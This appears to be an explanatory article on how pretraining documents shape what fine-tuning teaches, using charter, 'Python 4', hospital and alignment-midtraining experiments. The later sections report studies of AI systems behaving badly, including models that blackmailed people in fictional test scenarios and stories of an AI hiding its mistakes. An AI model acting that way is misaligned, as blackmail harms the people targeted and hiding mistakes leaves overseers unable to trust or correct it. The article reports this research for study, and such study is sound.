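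These scores also can't show whether practising five clauses helped GLM follow the other two. GLM may have followed the deferral clause only because it had read about it, and might have done so just as often without the practice. Testing this also requires scores from before fine-tuning, which the researchers' second experiment provides.

### Worked examples in the documents

About half of the charter documents included worked examples. One memo describes four crews that tied on both runs this year and days since their last run, and explains that the job should have gone to the crew with the most deferrals. Training on this memo gives the model an example of how the deferral clause is applied, even though fine-tuning never required the model to apply it.

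Baines and colleagues therefore replaced the worked examples of the two unpractised clauses with the same amount of description. They report that the benefit of reading was "reduced by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM and 0.35 in Gemma. These figures could be either the share lost or the share that remained.

A related test on Gemma 3 12B gave clearer numbers. The researchers removed the worked examples of all seven clauses from the documents, then fine-tuned the model on assignments where the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. They tested it on assignments where the two differed. The model chose the charter's crew 65% of the time after training on the usual documents, 37% after training on descriptions alone, and 22% after training on unrelated text, so descriptions alone gave about a third of the gain from the usual documents. Neither the usual documents nor the descriptions alone helped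 this smaller model much with the two unpractised clauses.

Even a third may overstate how much description contributes, because the instructions for writing the descriptive documents allowed brief illustrations. One supposedly descriptive memo, for example, explains that a crew with three deferrals comes before a crew with one. A hospital choosing pharmacology text therefore has a reason to include case histories in which someone notices a dangerous drug combination, as well as explanations of why it is dangerous.

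### Examples that fit two motives

Fine-tuning examples often fit more than one rule. If the crew chosen under the charter is always the cheapest one, the examples don't show whether to follow the charter or choose by price. Baines and colleagues used such examples to test whether the text a model is trained on before fine-tuning affects which rule it learns. They trained some models on text about clerks who follow the charter, others on text about clerks who choose the cheapest crew, and control models on unrelated text.

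The table shows how often the GLM models later chose the charter's crew and the cheapest crew when these differed. In the remaining cases, they chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones where the two rules led to different choices.

| Documents about | All examples fit both rules | 164 examples favour price | 164 examples favour the charter |
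|---|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% charter, 7% cheapest | 13% charter, 82% cheapest | 92% charter, 5% cheapest |
| Unrelated subjects | 37% charter, 55% cheapest | 5% charter, 92% cheapest | 77% charter, 9% cheapest |
| The lowest price | 5% charter, 92% cheapest | 0% charter, 62% cheapest | 38% charter, 46% cheapest |

When all the examples fit both rules, the model followed the charter about 90% of the time. But 164 contrary examples cut this to 13%. Increasing the charter documents about fivefold, to a billion tokens, left it at only 17%.

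The researchers describe a reversal in both directions, which overstates one of them. The model that had read about low prices still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew. After the same 164 examples, it chose the charter's crew 38% of the time, compared with 77% for the control model, so the reading still had a considerable effect.

The 164 examples were few compared with 190 million tokens of documents, but they were the only ones that distinguished between the two rules. In Xie and colleagues' account of how a model infers a task, examples that are equally probable under two patterns leave the odds between them unchanged, so a few examples that contradict one pattern can decide between them, however many ambiguous examples there are. Fine-tuning doesn't follow this account exactly, but the comparison makes the result less surprising.

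A few clear examples can also have as much effect as a large amount of text. On practised clauses, 164 examples favouring the charter raised the Gemma 3 12B control model's charter-following from 22% to 65%. Training on 50 million tokens of charter documents without those examples also gave 65%, and combining the two gave 88%.

Two GLM models that had read about the charter, one with the contrary examples and one without, acted on that information very differently, but asking them about the rules would not reveal the difference. Their answers about the charter's clauses were about equally accurate, and they were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

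The training method also matters. Under reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the Gemma 4 26B model trained on charter documents followed the charter only 8 points more often than its control. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter but still picked the cheapest crew.

### Practice that made unpractised rules rarer

For their second experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4". Four of its rules appeared in both the documents and the fine-tuning examples. For instance, every line ends in two semicolons, and list items are numbered from 1 instead of 0. Four other rules appeared only in the documents, including capitalised logical operators (AND instead of and) and underscores in large numbers.

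The researchers measured how often models used each rule on problems that called for it, before and after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples. About 90% of the examples were Python 4 programs. The table shows the average for each set of four rules.

| Model | Practised rules, before | Practised rules, after | Unpractised rules, before | Unpractised rules, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16.0% | 82.6% | 47.7% | 9.2% |
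| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% | 87.7% | 59.6% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75.8% | 91.2% | 74.6% | 49.6% |

Reading about the rules clearly had an effect, because control models, which had read nothing about Python 4, almost never used the unpractised rules. Practising related rules then removed part of this effect, so the models used the unpractised rules less than they had before.

These scores include the comparison missing from the charter figures. Fine-tuning lowered GLM's use of unpractised rules by 25 points when the model had first been trained on Python 4 documents, and by 0.4 points when it had first been trained on unrelated text. By the earlier formula, the extra transfer is −25 − (−0.4), or about −25 points, whereas simple concept sharing predicts a positive number.

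One possible reason is that none of the fine-tuning programs used the four unpractised rules, so the models may have learned a style of programming that avoids situations where those rules apply. The effect varied by rule. In GLM, use of capitalised operators fell from 64.8% to 21.9%, while use of underscores in large numbers rose from 57.0% to 62.5%.

An ordinary programming test would have given the opposite impression, because the models solved more problems after fine-tuning, including ones whose reference solutions used the unpractised rules. They almost always solved these with workarounds, such as multiplying two tables of numbers by hand instead of using the language's own operator. Similarly, a hospital could think its model had learned an interaction rule when the model had found the right answer another way.

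Practice doesn't always suppress unpractised rules, though. In a version of Gemma 4 31B that reasons before it answers, a little supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised the use of unpractised rules from very low levels to about 20%, and the use of practised rules to over 70%.

Baines and colleagues also calculated extra transfer when they repeated another team's experiment. The documents linked a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or pro-American values, and fine-tuning then taught the model to favour cream cheese. Extra transfer here meant that reading the documents made this fine-tuning more effective at spreading the wider value. Across six models and two values, it was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, borderline in one and undetectable in five. Practice can therefore bring out more of what a model has read, but it does not do so reliably.

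### Stories about AI systems

Researchers have also used documents to change models' dispositions, which can spread to many other tasks after fine-tuning on a narrow one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining*. For some of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios.

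Documents about well-behaved AI cut bad choices from 45% to 9% on scenarios that matched the documents, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios without matching documents. Documents about badly behaved AI had much less effect, raising bad choices from 45% to 51% on the matching scenarios and leaving them at 40% on the others.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of these documents on a stronger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about good AI behaviour, another trained on the same amount about bad behaviour, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and programming, with no safety training.

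On the scenarios that Tice's group had used, the copies ranked in the expected order, and the differences were smaller on scenarios without matching documents. On most of the chat tests, which resembled the documents less, the two copies trained on stories scored about the same, and their scores were at least as high as those of the copy trained on none. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on stories of bad behaviour did better than the copy trained on stories of good behaviour. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies did about equally well on average.

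OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story make alignment failures more salient to the model, which might help it learn good behaviour from later reinforcement learning. A story about an AI that hides a mistake and one about an AI that reports it both require the model to represent the choice between hiding and reporting. The model would learn this concept from the stories, and later training would determine which option it prefers. If so, a hospital's model might learn to check prescriptions just as well from reports of missed drug interactions as from those of caught ones.

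This salience hypothesis could also explain a result from Tice and colleagues. After further training, their model trained on extra stories about bad AI made fewer bad choices than the model without them. But they also found that some ways of adding such stories left models worse even after later training, so salience can't be the only factor.

The OpenAI experiment doesn't test the hypothesis well, because the copy without stories got no other text in their place. Any additional training might have raised the scores. A copy trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject would help rule this out, as would one trained on neutral text about AI. The stories may also have made the models better at recognising that they were being tested, a possibility OpenAI raises.

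### Why other experiments found larger effects

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports more encouraging results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about AI behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Training on both reduced how often a model blackmailed someone in fictional test scenarios from 65% to 19%. The researchers hoped that once a model had a detailed picture of this character, fine-tuning it on some of the traits would lead it to show the others too. The charter experiment tested the same idea with clauses instead of traits.

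Kutasov and colleagues also found that plain demonstrations can teach little. Training on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted a temptation similar to those in the tests reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses explained more of the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people on their own dilemmas, worked at least as well. This transfer is more impressive because the model was trained only to give advice but was tested on its own actions.

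The answers in the charter examples named the chosen crew but gave no such explanations. Baines and colleagues tried adding short statements that the clerk was following the charter, with little effect, but a stock phrase is a weak substitute for explaining why one crew should come before another. The charter experiment would be worth repeating with answers that explain each choice.

Later training can also erase the advantage of training on documents, even when it doesn't contradict them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that encouraged compassion for animals and another on questions and answers with the same aim. The first scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning and the second 40%. After about 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, both scored about 52%. The documents contained about 27 times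 as many relevant tokens as the answers, so the initial gap doesn't show that documents are the better format. The fact that the gap disappeared is more informative, although these models had been instruction-tuned before they saw the documents, and instruction tuning usually comes afterwards.

The charter and Python 4 results need repeating too, because most conditions had only one training run and the main charter result depends on two unpractised clauses. The instruction tuning was much lighter than a commercial model would get, and the researchers relied on public methods, so AI companies may have better ones. I put more weight on the large effects, such as the drop from 90% to 13%, than on Gemma's 11-point gain on the unpractised clauses.

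The safest course for a hospital is to include at least a few fine-tuning examples of every rule that matters, even if the model has already read about them. Where that isn't possible, the documents should show the rule in use. The hospital should also test each rule separately before and after fine-tuning, checking both whether the model applies the rule and whether its answer is right. If the model flags interactions less often after practising summaries, the hospital can add interaction examples to the training data.
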